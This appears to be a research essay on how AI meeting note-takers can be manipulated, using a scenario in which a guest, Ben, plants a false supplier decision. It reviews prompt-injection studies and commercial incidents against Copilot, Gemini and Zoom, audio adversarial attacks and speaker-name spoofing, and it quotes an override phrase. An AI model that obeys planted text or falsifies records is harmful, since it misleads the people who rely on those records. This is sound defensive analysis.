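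The other two tasks were less vulnerable to imitated structure. When the undefended model had to label an entry, false authority succeeded in 68% of cases, imitated structure in 17% and plain commands in none. When it had to recommend a response, imitated structure succeeded in 39% of cases, false authority in 34% and plain commands in 9%. The researchers' explanation is that a summariser makes more decisions, such as which evidence matters, what to omit and how to express uncertainty, and planted text can influence each one.

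Across all tasks, the average success rate of planted text fell from 26.6% with no defence to 17.3% with tags, 13.2% with tags and the filter, and 11.8% with tags and fixed output. These averages include the commands made to look encoded, which never worked. Without them, the average would fall from about 35% to 16%, which is still a large improvement, but a larger share of attacks would still succeed.

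Fixed output gave the lowest average attack success rate, but in the labelling task, false authority succeeded in 33% of cases with fixed output and only 15% with tags alone. Pandey and Bhujang point out that the restriction applies after the model has read the false claim. By then the model may already have reached the wrong conclusion, and the restriction only limits what it can write. Similarly, a note-taker with a fixed list of decision labels could still choose "Aligned" for a decision that the team had postponed.

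The study does not report how often the model omitted an intrusion from its summary when nobody had planted any text. The commands made to look encoded serve as a rough substitute. None succeeded in 120 undefended summaries, so the model's ordinary rate of omission was probably below about 3%, which explains very little of the 96%.

It is harder to know what the result means for meetings. The logs were artificial, and GPT-4o mini dates from 2024. A log entry is also short, so the planted text makes up much of what the model reads, whereas Ben's message would be one line among thousands of words, some of which contradict it. But meetings, unlike log entries, normally contain legitimate requests to whoever writes the summary, and a model that has learned to follow such requests may be easier to mislead.

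Even the ranking of the methods may differ in other settings. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a large public competition in which explicit commands succeeded 3.4% of the time, the same rate as instructions embedded in legitimate-looking material. One embedded example was disguised as the automatic transcription of a voice memo. The contestants were trying to make AI agents take actions rather than alter a summary, so this result doesn't contradict the log study, but it is a reason not to dismiss plain commands.

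Old results can be a very poor guide to how a newer model behaves. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst based on earlier research, and it predicted that plain commands would make the undefended labeller call 92% of malicious logs benign. With GPT-4o mini, the actual figure was zero. The rates for GPT-4o mini may not apply to a company's current note-taker either, so the company would have to test it to know how it behaves.

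### Why a missing decision is hard to detect

Pandey and Bhujang report that imitated structure succeeded against the undefended model in 96% of cases. The model left out the intrusion, described it too mildly or concluded that no action was necessary. They counted no summaries in which the model used an explicit benign label. That count may be too low, since in one successful output that they print, the model wrote that the entry "has been classified as benign". Even so, a monitor that looked only for such labels would have missed nearly all of these failures.

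A check for false statements in meeting notes has the same difficulty. It searches the transcript for support for each sentence in the summary. The notes that Ben got through careful phrasing would pass, because they leave out Ana's postponement and the check doesn't look for omissions.

A softened statement can also pass a check against the transcript. If the notes record that Chloe "mentioned a security test", the transcript supports this, but a reader wouldn't learn that the choice of supplier depends on the test.

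To find an omission, the software has to list the decisions and tasks in the transcript and look for each one in the notes. This is harder than checking that each item in the notes appears in the transcript, because a good summary leaves out most of what people say. The software has to judge which omissions matter, and the planted text was meant to influence that judgement. If the checker is a language model that reads the same transcript, it also reads the planted text.

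### Attacks on products in use

Security researchers have shown that planted text can change the output of commercial assistants, including some that people use alongside meetings. *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, published by the security company Permiso in March 2026, describes adding instructions to emails and then asking Microsoft Copilot to summarise them. Permiso tested this with the Summarize button in Outlook, the Copilot pane in Outlook and Copilot in Teams.

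When Permiso put an obvious command in an email, Copilot recognised it and refused to summarise the email. The results varied when Permiso put the instruction in a longer, more natural message. The Summarize button sometimes produced a normal summary and sometimes included traces of the planted text. The Outlook pane was usually more cautious. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to comply, adding the attacker's text to the end of a normal summary.

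Permiso used this to add a false security alert with a link. It also found that Copilot sometimes put recent internal messages into the link, so a click could have sent them to the attacker. Permiso doesn't give success rates, and its Teams test involved an email, not a meeting. Its findings do show that one product name can cover several systems with different weaknesses, so a test of Copilot in Outlook may not predict what Copilot in Teams will do.

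Permiso reported the problem to Microsoft on 23 January 2026, and Microsoft completed its fixes on 11 March. Microsoft had traced part of the problem to how some versions of the software displayed content and handled links. Fixing those faults could prevent data theft but still let a false sentence into a summary. Permiso does not describe the fixes in enough detail to show whether this is still possible.

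SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) describes an attack on Google's assistant that the security company Miggo demonstrated. The attacker sent a calendar invitation with an instruction in its description. When the user later asked Gemini an ordinary question about their schedule, Gemini read the calendar entries, followed the instruction, summarised the user's private meetings and put the summary into a new calendar event. In some companies' configurations, the attacker could see that event.

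Google confirmed the findings and mitigated the vulnerability. The attack had avoided the existing defences because its instruction, to summarise some meetings and create an event, looked like a normal request to a calendar assistant. It was harmful only because of who wrote it and who could see the result. Miggo's attack was meant to steal information rather than falsify a record, but it shows that text in an invitation can direct what an assistant does.

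An attack through a Word file comes closer to falsifying a record. Håkon Måløy, a data scientist, hid instructions in a document that Copilot used as source material for a new one. TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* reports that Copilot halved every financial figure in a quarterly report without telling the user. Copilot also copied the hidden instructions into the new document, where they could affect later work.

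Måløy reported this in March 2026. Microsoft's first fix, in early April, blocked his original wording, but he succeeded with different wording the same week. Microsoft upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5 on 14 July, and he succeeded against the new model the next day. The attack still worked when he published on 28 July, although Microsoft told reporters that it had addressed his findings. Blocking one phrasing, or even upgrading the model, may therefore not stop the attack.

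No one seems to have published a test in which planted content changed a commercial note-taker's meeting summary. The nearest examples come from QAwerk, a software-testing company that tried commands on the chatbots of three such products. Its *Bugs Found in Otter.ai SaaS* reports that Otter.ai's chatbot wrote a poem about cats after a tester typed a command to ignore all previous instructions and write one. *5 Prompt Injection Examples and How to Defend Against Each* reports that Fathom's chatbot began to reveal its confidential instructions when a tester asked it to complete a sentence about them. The third chatbot, Jamie's, stopped responding after it received an encoded command.

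In all these cases, the user typed the command directly into the chatbot. A user is entitled to give a chatbot instructions, so a cat poem is weak evidence of whether Otter's summariser would obey a guest. The Otter chatbot also failed to find a text message that the tester had posted in a channel. QAwerk treats this as a bug, but it would also mean that an attacker could not reach the chatbot by posting a message there.

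PromptArmor's *Attacker Takes Over Zoom AI* describes a more serious attack on Zoom's assistant, ZoomMate, which uses a malicious add-on or a prompt injection to steal meeting data and messages. It does not show a false summary, so the evidence that attackers can change meeting notes is indirect. Researchers have changed summaries in a laboratory and in commercial email software, and at least some note-takers are probably vulnerable too, but nobody has published a success rate for attacks on them.

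### Classifying Ben's message

Suppose Ben tries the chat. As Ana closes the meeting, he posts a message to everyone claiming that the team has agreed on his firm and asking for the notes to record this, with the security test as a routine follow-up. The message uses ordinary language and doesn't mention AI or tell anyone to ignore anything.

To describe such a message precisely, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, classify prompt injections along nine dimensions, each with two categories. Some dimensions concern the planted text, while others depend on what the user asked for and how the system works. For example, a sentence asking for a report to be sent to a certain address is only content if the user wants a summary of the document, but it is a legitimate command if the user asks the assistant to carry out the document's instructions.

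Ana's task for the note-taker is to summarise the meeting accurately. Ben's message then has the following classification:

| Dimension | Ben's message | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | Untrusted | The system treats guests as untrusted |
| Fragmentation | Single payload | One message contains the whole attack |
| Presentation visibility | Visible | Participants can read it in the chat |
| Instruction interpretability | Directly interpretable | It is in ordinary language |
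| Conditionality | Unconditional | It applies whatever anyone later asks |
| Agent state modification | None | It asks for no lasting change to the assistant's memory |
| Topic relation | On-topic | It concerns the decision that the notes should record |
| Intended effect | Content only | The note-taker still writes a summary, with different content |
| Original-task completion | Disrupting | An accurate summary can't contain the false decision |

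Some of these labels depend on details of the system. The source is untrusted only if the note-taker distinguishes guests from employees, which a product may not do if it feeds every chat message into the prompt in the same way. Visibility depends on who is reviewing the notes. Ana can see Ben's message in the chat, but a manager who receives only the notes by email can't.

Small changes to the attack would change other labels. If Ben split the false claim between a spoken remark and a chat message, so that neither was enough alone, the attack would have multiple payloads, and a check that examined each one separately might miss it. If he only asked the note-taker to add his phone number to an otherwise correct summary, the attack would preserve the original task.

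The combination of "on-topic" and "content only" matters most here. Software can detect and block an unexpected action, such as an assistant sending an email when the user wanted a summary. Ben's attack produces no such action, because Ana gets the meeting notes she asked for, including a takeaway about the supplier.

A prompt injection can make a commercial assistant give the wrong answer even when answering is the right action. According to SecurityWeek, the security company Zenity demonstrated one that made Gemini answer a user's question with the attacker's bank account details.

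Chang and colleagues tested whether such attacks are harder for models to resist. They used a model to rewrite 40 attacks from AgentDojo, a collection of test tasks for AI assistants. Each new version was on-topic, aimed to change only content, and took effect under a stated condition. On GPT-5.6-Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, with no added defence, none of the original attacks worked, but seven of the rewritten ones (17.5%) did. For GPT-4o mini, the success rate rose from zero to 45%.

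The rewriting could also change the user's task and the attacker's goal, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of any one property. The rates are rough because there were only 40 cases. But if the researchers had tested only the original attacks, GPT-5.6-Luna would have had a perfect score.

### The same message from an employee

Now suppose Dev, who wants to settle the budget, posts the same message. Eight of the nine labels stay the same. If the company's system trusts its employees, the source label changes to trusted, and any protection that applies only to guests no longer helps. Chang and colleagues give a similar example, in which an outsider and an employee email the same instruction and the system treats only the outsider's as untrusted.

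Treating Dev as untrusted too would not be a good solution, because employees' messages contain much of what the notes should record, including corrections. If the team really had changed its mind in the last minute of the call, a summariser that ignored Dev's message would produce a false record.

The same words can be an honest correction in one meeting and planted content in another. A filter that reads only the message can't distinguish the two, so if it blocks the false message, it also blocks the honest one. Better training can't fix this because the text is identical in both cases.

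The rest of the transcript helps somewhat, because Ana said the team was postponing the choice and the model can detect that Dev's message conflicts with this. But people in meetings often reverse an earlier decision, and a summariser should usually record the later one. Nobody objected to Dev's message, which might mean that everyone agreed or had already left the call.

Dev could make the message harder to catch by leaving out the request. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) uses test emails that refer to invented approvals, policies or earlier agreements without telling the assistant to do anything. Both the harmful and the harmless emails must contain the word "assistant", so a detector can't use that word to tell them apart. If Dev writes only that the team has chosen Ben's firm, a search for instructions will find none, and the summariser has to work out that the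 statement is false.

For that, the system would need more information than whether Dev is an employee. Chang and colleagues note that trust in a source doesn't authorise every instruction it contains. Dev can reliably report that the price fits the budget, but Ana chooses the supplier, and a summariser that receives only names and text may have no way to determine this.

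## Manipulation through sound and speaker attribution

The summariser may also receive the wrong speaker names. When people share a microphone, the note-taker relies on sound to tell them apart, so someone who controls the sound can influence both the names and the words. This may leave evidence for a later check, depending partly on whether the note-taker transcribes the speech before a language model processes it.

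### Transcript-first and direct-audio designs

In a transcript-first design, a speech recogniser writes a transcript and a language model summarises it. Microsoft describes Copilot in Teams this way, and Zoom's summaries work similarly. The language model never receives the sound, so an attack through sound has to change the transcript first. If the organisation has kept the transcript, anyone who doubts the notes can search it for words that nobody remembers hearing.

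In a direct-audio design, the model receives the sound itself along with written instructions. This is faster and preserves information that a transcript loses, such as tone of voice. But an instruction hidden in the sound can then change the summary without first being converted to text, and it may not appear in the transcript even if the product makes one. A reader might find a takeaway that nothing in the transcript supports, which is a reason to doubt the takeaway but doesn't show where it came from.

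Products that transcribe a meeting before summarising it can also be manipulated through sound. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier attacks in which altered sound made speech recognisers write the wrong text. An added sentence would be fairly easy to find in a transcript, but a changed date would be harder to notice because "14 May" looks as normal as "14 March". Only the recording or people's memories could show the difference.

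### A hidden instruction in ordinary sound

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of attacks on direct-audio models. Its attack, AudioHijack, starts with a short clip of speech, music or other sound. A program changes the clip slightly, over thousands of steps, until the model tends to give an answer the attacker has chosen. At each step, the program uses the model's internal calculations to find a change that makes this answer more likely, so the attacker needs a copy of the model.

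The changes resemble natural room echo. The researchers call them imperceptible based on acoustic measurements, but did not test them on listeners.

An attacker usually can't know what a user will ask the model to do with a recording. The researchers therefore prepared each clip using 100 user requests and tested it on 100 others. They tried to make 13 models refuse requests, claim the audio was empty, state falsehoods, pass on malicious links, adopt a persona or misuse tools such as email. Average success ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the goal. One model, SpeechGPT, was much harder to manipulate, with success rates between 15% and 42%.

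The attack also worked on commercial voice agents from Microsoft Azure and Mistral AI. Both companies have published models closely related to the ones behind these agents. Attempts to produce false statements, the goal most like planting a false takeaway, succeeded 83% of the time on Microsoft's agent, 55% on Mistral's smaller agent and 37% on a larger Mistral agent. The larger agent shares its audio-processing component with the published model but has a different language model. The researchers used only clips that had already worked on the published models, so clips not screened this way would probably succeed less often.

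Chen and colleagues describe a scenario in which a participant in an online meeting sends the altered sound through their own microphone. They give Zoom AI Companion as an example, although Zoom's documentation describes a design that produces a transcript first. They did not test it or any other meeting tool, and they did not try to produce a false decision or a missing action item.

The part of the study closest to a meeting used longer recordings from companies' earnings calls. The researchers altered 15 seconds of each recording to try to make a small model, Gemma 3n, claim that it could not process the audio. The success rate fell from 97% with one-minute recordings to 58% with ten-minute ones. Altering 30 seconds raised the rate for ten-minute recordings to 89%. An hour-long meeting might weaken the attack further, but someone who gives a long presentation could alter much more than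 30 seconds.

The attack was difficult to detect from the model's answers. When the researchers asked a model whether its answer matched the user's request, it caught only 28% of attacks. A detector that measured how much the model relied on the audio, compared with the user's request, caught 93%, but only 69% when the attacker adapted to it. The detector also needs access to the model's internals.

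### A command underneath someone else's speech

In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who has no copy of the model. They overlaid a spoken command on a recording of a user's request. To stop the user from noticing or understanding the command, they used ten methods of three kinds: sounds above the range of human hearing, speech distorted to resemble noise, and clear speech that was very fast, in a dialect or in a foreign language.

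The attacks succeeded 49.4% of the time on average across 11 agents, and 69.1% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, the most vulnerable of them. With Gemini 3 Pro, foreign-language commands succeeded 90.5% of the time and whispered ones only 16%. The least vulnerable agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was also the worst at carrying out ordinary requests, so some attacks may have failed only because it could not process the commands.

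The attack often interfered with the user's request. Gemini 3 Pro completed 93% of requests without an attack and 41% with one, so many users would have noticed a problem. In a meeting, the equivalent might be a missing or garbled remark, which is easier to overlook.

Liu and colleagues also ran a listening study with 20 volunteers from their laboratory, all with normal hearing. The volunteers asked a Doubao AI Smartphone for the weather and a travel route while nearby equipment played commands. Each took part in 30 trials without knowing when an attack would happen. They rarely noticed the inaudible commands, which succeeded about 60% of the time, but were more likely to notice the distorted ones. When the command was in a dialect or foreign language, they could notice a voice without understanding the words.

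That might work in a busy meeting room too. But a note-taker that transcribes the audio before summarising it would probably write the foreign sentence, or some nonsense in its place, into the transcript, leaving at least a trace that a reader could find.

### Why the defence has trouble with meetings

The same researchers built a defence called CADV. It separates the mixed sound into two tracks, checks whether the voices differ, and checks whether the quieter track contains meaningful speech. If all three steps point to an intruder, it blocks the command. CADV detected up to 96% of attacks, depending on the attack method. It reduced the attacks' average success rate from 70.6% to 2.3% for one high-frequency method, but only from 72.4% to 29.0% for foreign-language commands.

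To measure false alarms, the researchers played harmless requests over background noise. CADV wrongly blocked at most 1.5% of them in a station, in traffic, on a bus and in a park. It blocked 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a small meeting room where several people were talking.

This limit matters because a second voice saying something meaningful is suspicious when one person is talking to a phone, but normal in a meeting. In *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026) used office recordings in which about 30% of the speech overlapped. If a meeting had 100 moments of overlapping speech and one contained an attack, CADV, with a false-alarm rate of 35%, would raise about 35 false alarms and at most one real one, which is too many for people to keep checking.

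Blocking the speech automatically could be worse. If Chloe mentioned the security test while Dev was still talking, the defence might remove her remark, which is what Ben wants. Ben could also avoid triggering the defence by speaking in turn. Liu and colleagues expect the defence to be less reliable against a recording or good imitation of the user's own voice.

CADV might work better if the platform applied it to each participant's audio before mixing the streams, though nobody seems to have tested this. A second voice on Ben's connection would be unusual, but it would be normal to hear several voices from a conference room.

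### Getting the sound through a call

Conferencing software compresses audio with a codec, which discards details that listeners are unlikely to miss, and it also suppresses background noise. Both processes can destroy the small changes that a hidden instruction depends on.

In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) played attack audio from a laptop and recorded it on a phone. Without further processing, the recording always made the model produce the chosen phrase. Full noise reduction, a change of sampling rate, and compression with the EnCodec codec each reduced success to zero, but noise reduction at 75% strength had no effect. When the researchers gave the model the original file instead of the phone recording, the attack succeeded 70% of the time even after full noise reduction. A remote guest like Ben could also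 bypass the loudspeaker by feeding a file directly into the call.

Sadasivan and colleagues warned that attackers could adapt to such processing, and Roh and colleagues later did this for compression by altering the parts of the sound that codecs preserve. In a test on one model with 50 recordings, their attack succeeded 85.5% of the time on average after compression with Opus, a codec common in internet calls. An ordinary attack that the researchers had also prepared for compression never succeeded more than 26% of the time.

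One of their tests resembles a falsified meeting summary. A model listened to job interviews and gave a hiring verdict, while the attacker tried to force a strong recommendation regardless of what the candidate said. With English interviews, the attack succeeded 84% of the time at moderate Opus data rates and 48% at the lowest rate. In a small test of target length, success was high for up to eight words, which could easily be enough for a false takeaway, and declined at 15 to 20 words.

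So compression is not a reliable defence by itself. But the attacker still needs a copy of the model, and audio prepared for one of the three models did not work on the other two. The researchers did not test compression together with noise suppression or in a real call. There seems to be no published test of attack audio sent through Teams, Zoom or Meet to a working note-taker.

At present, a hidden sound is a poor choice for Ben. He probably can't get the model behind a commercial note-taker, he can't test the sound on the full processing chain, and a transcript-first product may transcribe whatever he adds. Inaudible commands would be harder still. They rely on how a microphone responds to very high frequencies, so he would need special equipment in the room. The risk is greater for an organisation that runs its own note-taker on a published direct-audio model, since Ben can download the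 same model and practise on it.

### How often software gets the speaker wrong

Attacks on speaker attribution need much less skill, partly because attribution is already unreliable. A common measure of its errors, the diarisation error rate, adds up missed speech, speech detected where there is none, and speech attributed to the wrong person, then divides the sum by total speaking time.

*Benchmarking Diarization Models* (Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues, 2025) compared five systems on 196.6 hours of conversation in several languages. Missed speech caused the most errors, followed by confusion between speakers, especially when there were many of them. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one system on recordings of local government meetings in American cities. Vispute's team tested five commercial services on 129 office meetings, each recorded with one microphone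 placed away from the speakers.

| Evaluation | Recordings | Diarisation error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lanzendörfer and colleagues | Conversations in several languages | 11.2% for the best system, 13.3% for an open-source one |
| *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* | Seven local government meetings | 0.4% to 22%, depending on the meeting |
| Vispute and colleagues | Office meetings, one distant microphone | 25.4% to 44.1%, depending on the service |

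The scoring rules differ, so the rows are not a ranking. Vispute's team allowed no tolerance at the start and end of a turn, and had to reconstruct the turns for three of the services. In the local government study, annotators corrected the software's draft instead of starting from scratch, which may have made the software look more accurate. That software was nearly perfect in one formal meeting but wrong about a fifth of the time in noisy subcommittees where people interrupted one another. Many project meetings are probably more like the subcommittees.

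Vispute and colleagues also counted words that were wrong, missing, extra or under the wrong speaker. Error rates across the five services ranged from 33.6% to 55.1%, and from 43.6% to 74.1% with added noise. The service with the 55.1% rate recognised words almost as well as the best one, so much of its disadvantage probably came from the speaker labels. The researchers work for Foyer, whose own system was in the comparison.

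These rates apply when people share a microphone, as they do in a conference room. Microsoft states that without speaker recognition, Teams attributes speech to the room in its AI notes. Speaker recognition fails for people who haven't registered their voices and, according to Microsoft's troubleshooting page, in meetings with more than 20 registered voices. Boston University warns Zoom users that task assignment may not work properly when several people share a conference room. A user reports in *AI Companion in Hybrid Meetings*, a post on Zoom's forum, that Zoom attributed everything said in the room to the account signed in on the equipment.

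A wrong speaker label doesn't always produce a wrong action item. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) notes that a language model can compensate for some errors in transcription and attribution. For example, if Ana replies "Thanks, Chloe" to a mislabelled promise, the model may work out that Chloe made it. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, and Vispute's team leaves the effect on action items to future work.

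### Words that nobody said

Speech recognisers sometimes write words when nobody is speaking. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) tested Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser. The large-v3 version wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips containing only background room noise. The part of Whisper that writes the text is a language model, which tends to produce a fluent sentence even when the audio contains little information.

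The problem is less frequent in real meetings because they contain more speech. Zolkepli searched several collections of recordings and found clear failures in 2.94% of clips from meetings recorded with distant microphones and 0.39% of clips from conference calls. These figures cover only long repetitions and words written where a separate detector found no speech. Newer recognisers have the same weakness. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of files that contained only noise.

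Ben could leave his microphone open with music playing to make the recogniser invent text, but he couldn't choose what it writes. The invented text is usually a stock phrase, such as "thank you for watching", so it is unlikely to name his firm. But if Ana asks whether anyone objects and the recogniser fills the silence with "Okay, thank you", the summariser might wrongly treat this as agreement.

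### How Chloe's commitment could move

Suppose Ana, Chloe and Dev share a conference room and Ben joins by video. Chloe says, "I can finish the security test by 14 March." The table shows how the action item might change.

| What happens | Speaker label in the transcript | Possible action item |
|---|---|---|
| The software identifies Chloe correctly | Chloe | Chloe will finish the security test by 14 March |
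| The software can't separate the people in the room | Conference room | Finish the security test by 14 March (no owner) |
| Ana has signed in the room equipment with her account | Ana | Ana will finish the security test by 14 March |
| The software confuses Chloe's voice with Dev's | Dev | Dev will finish the security test by 14 March |
| Ben renames himself "Chloe" and later says, "I'll need until May" | Chloe | Chloe will finish the security test in May |

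Only the last row involves an attacker. The others are ordinary errors, although Ben might benefit from them, because a test may never happen if nobody knows they are responsible for it.

Participants can change their display names in seconds if the host permits it. According to Webex's *Edit display names in meetings and webinars*, participants can edit their own names, and recordings and usage reports show the edited version. Zoom lets hosts decide whether participants can rename themselves, and the University of Wisconsin-Madison has turned renaming off by default. It isn't clear how each product uses edited names in its summaries. But in *Correcting Participants Names*, a user's summary had named the wrong person, and a Zoom employee advised making sure that everyone had the correct display name, which suggests that display names affect Zoom's summaries.

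The employee also recommends that people say their names before they speak. This helps honest participants, but it would also let Ben begin a remark with "Chloe here".

Both tricks can fail because Chloe and her colleagues can hear Ben. They would probably object unless Chloe had left and the others didn't know her voice well, as in a large call with cameras off. A convincing imitation of her voice, made by a person or software, might deceive people in the meeting too. It might also deceive a system that matches voices to stored profiles, since Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which fake voices defeated speaker recognition. There seems to be no published test in which a false name or a cloned voice changed a note-taker's action items.

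*Evaluation-as-Search* (2026), a study of failures in meeting assistants, lists several that can happen without an attacker, such as assigning a statement to the wrong participant or inventing an owner and due date from general discussion. A test could isolate the effect of the speaker label by comparing two transcripts that differ only in the name on Chloe's line.

An attribution attack also removes much of the advantage of a transcript-first design, because the notes and the transcript share the same wrong speaker label. When Chloe says she never moved the deadline to May, a colleague who checks the transcript will find her name beside the words. If the organisation has kept the recording, it could show who spoke, unless Ben used a good copy of her voice.

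## What a false summary causes afterwards

Suppose Ben's chat message works, and the note-taker writes:

> Takeaway: The team chose Ben's firm. A routine security test will follow.
>
> Action item: Dev will send Ben's firm a contract by Friday.

Ana actually postponed the choice, and nobody asked Dev to send anything. If she saw these lines the same day, she could correct them in a minute. Correcting them gets harder as people and software copy them elsewhere, because the copies lose the context that would expose the mistake and look like separate sources.

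### How the false task spreads

The recap email goes out first. According to ABC News, a note-taker can deliver the main points and a to-do list for all participants within seconds after an hour-long meeting ends. This is the best chance to catch the error, because Ana, Chloe and Dev all heard what Ana said. But they may already be in another meeting, or read only the lines that mention them. If nobody replies, a later reader may take their silence for agreement. The email may also affect their memories. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes an experiment in which people misremembered a video to fit an incorrect summary of it.

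Next, someone copies the action item into the team's task tracker, or a connected tool does it automatically. The entry has an owner, a due date and a status, but probably no quotation from the meeting. Dev is likely to notice it because he has to do the work, and one question to Ana would expose the error. But he might assume she made the decision while he wasn't listening, and send the contract because it is due on Friday. Once he marks the task complete, the tracker shows that an employee acted on the decision, which makes the decision look real.

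Dev's manager missed the meeting and reads only the summary. The summary seems plausible to her because she knew that the team needed a supplier and that the price fitted the budget. She would discover the error if she asked Ana why the team chose Ben's firm, but if she instead asks Dev whether the contract has gone out, he says yes, and she approves the spending. Her approval looks like a second opinion, although she based it on the same false line. Other people may be in her position too, since *A senior comms exec says your AI notetaker could be your company's biggest liability* (Angelo, 2026) reports that some younger workers send a note-taker to meetings instead of attending.

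Sending the notes to more people helps catch an error only if those people know what happened at the meeting. Suppose each of the three employees who attended has a 40% chance of noticing and reporting the error. If those chances are independent, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.6³, or about 22%. Adding ten recipients who weren't there would hardly change that figure. The real figure is probably higher, because each of the three may assume that the others have checked.

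At the next meeting, the summariser may receive the old notes as context, as the experimental system in *OSynth* does. Chloe reports that her test has found two problems. If Ana replies that this is why the team still hasn't chosen a supplier, the new notes should contradict the old ones. If nobody mentions the postponement, the summariser may record the problems as if the team had already chosen the supplier. The two sets of notes then agree, and a reader may not realise that the second drew on the first.

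Months later, a new colleague asks the company's assistant which supplier the team chose. Some note-takers build searchable knowledge bases from past meetings, as Thomas and Pregasen point out. The assistant finds two sets of notes, a completed task and a manager's approval, all of which go back to one chat message. It answers that the team chose Ben's firm because the price fitted the budget. The colleague could still discover the mistake if the answer links to its sources and someone has kept the transcript of the first meeting, but the four records are convincing because they agree.

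Ana can correct the original notes, but the emails, the tracker and the assistant's stored notes will stay wrong unless someone updates them too. Nobody seems to have tracked a false line through a real organisation, so it isn't clear how often people catch the error at each step.

### When the software can also act

So far, a person has had to act on the false task, and each person involved had a chance to question it. An agent, an AI system that can take actions such as sending messages or editing files, could remove that chance. It might read the action item, fill in a contract template and send it from Dev's account. Ben's firm would then have a contract from a real company address before Dev had opened the notes.

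The harm from a false summary depends on what the agent is allowed to do without approval. Dev can delete an unwanted draft, but he may not be able to cancel a contract or recover a payment.

PromptArmor's attack on Zoom's assistant, ZoomMate, shows how much access such an agent can have. ZoomMate works with data from across a user's Zoom account and from connected services such as OneDrive. In the demonstration, the user had installed a malicious add-on and asked for a report on the week's meetings. The add-on let the attacker send commands to the environment where ZoomMate runs code, and so take data from Zoom and the connected services.

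Clicking "stop" or closing Zoom did not end the attack, because the code was running on Zoom's servers. The user received a normal-looking report despite the attack, so a good summary is not evidence that an agent did only what the user asked.

Zoom warns users that it has not verified such add-ons and that they should install one only if they trust its creator. PromptArmor found no specific fault to report to Zoom, because the assistant's open internet access appears to be intentional.

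The attack only stole data, but stolen transcripts would show an attacker which decisions were still open and how the team talks about them. This would help the attacker write a believable false line.

### Who bears the cost

Dev now has a task that he never accepted. If he ignores it, he appears to have missed a deadline and has to prove that he never agreed to the task.

Chloe made the choice of supplier depend on a test, but the notes call the test routine, so her objection is lost. Objections can also be lost without an attacker. *Effective Board Minutes and the Use of AI* (2025), a joint statement by two professional bodies, the AICD and the Governance Institute of Australia, warns that AI-written minutes may favour a dominant speaker or whoever sits closest to the microphone. If the software also receives the board papers, it may follow management's recommendations and leave out directors'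 challenges to them. Someone who writes those papers could exploit this. A missing challenge is also a legal risk for directors, because a court may doubt that the board considered an issue if the minutes don't mention it.

The company may spend money on a product that nobody approved, or stop talking to other suppliers because it thinks it has already chosen one. A wrongly recorded decision can also cause legal trouble before anyone acts on it. Many countries require employers to inform or consult employee representatives about major workforce changes. Clifford Chance's *Generative AI tools in the boardroom?* (2026) warns that AI notes could trigger these duties early if they report a decision while the board is still considering its options. Employers that fail to comply can face civil and criminal penalties.

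A false summary can also shift blame. Suppose the company buys Ben's product and it leaks customer data. An investigator will read in the notes that the team chose the product and treated the security test as a formality, and may ask why Chloe didn't object. The notes also protect Ben, because they attribute the decision to the team.

If the company disciplines Chloe because of the notes, it may face a legal problem. DAC Beachcroft, a British law firm, writes that an employer may struggle to show reasonable grounds for believing that an employee committed misconduct if that belief comes from an AI summary that omits context or misstates the evidence.

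### How AI notes compare with approved minutes

Most legal guidance concerns board meetings, for which the law requires minutes. In Australia, properly signed minutes are evidence of what the board decided unless someone proves otherwise. The AICD and Governance Institute of Australia say that an AI transcript does not satisfy the legal duty to keep minutes.

The advice for British companies is similar. Clifford Chance recommends a written policy stating that AI transcripts and summaries are temporary aids, with the board approving formal minutes at its next meeting. It also advises against relying on AI-generated action lists without checking them. White & Case's *When every word is recorded* recommends that companies review any AI output before it becomes a formal record and decide which version is official.

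A false line in an AI draft therefore has little formal standing at first, but it becomes much more dangerous if the board approves the draft without noticing it. The Australian statement notes that courts give minutes more weight than an individual's recollection, so a director who remembered the meeting correctly would have to argue against the company's record.

Approved minutes also reflect the board's preferences. In ABA Journal's *Use humans, not AI, to take meeting notes, attorneys say*, the lawyer Doug Raymond advises making sure that minutes have "the emphasis that the board would like". But a board can read the draft and argue about the emphasis before approving it.

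Ana's meeting is a project meeting, so it probably has no approved minutes. The AI notes may be the only written account, so people could check them only against their memories.

### Who can demand the notes in a lawsuit

During discovery in an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, whether or not they are official records. Skadden (2026) expects that companies would probably have to hand over recordings, transcripts and AI-drafted minutes of board meetings. PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026) cites the law firm Fisher Phillips as saying that employees' lawyers now routinely request such material.

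Lewis Silkin's *AI in the Employment Tribunal* (2025) explains that "documents", for the purposes of "disclosure" in British employment tribunals, include anything in which someone has recorded information of any kind. The article discusses AI prompts and their results, but the definition is broad enough to include meeting notes.

One meeting may leave a recording, a transcript, a summary and a list of action items, and Thomas and Pregasen note that each could contradict other evidence. Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (2026) warns that an AI transcript may cast doubt on the formal minutes if the two differ. A manipulated summary could do the same, even if the board never approved the summary.

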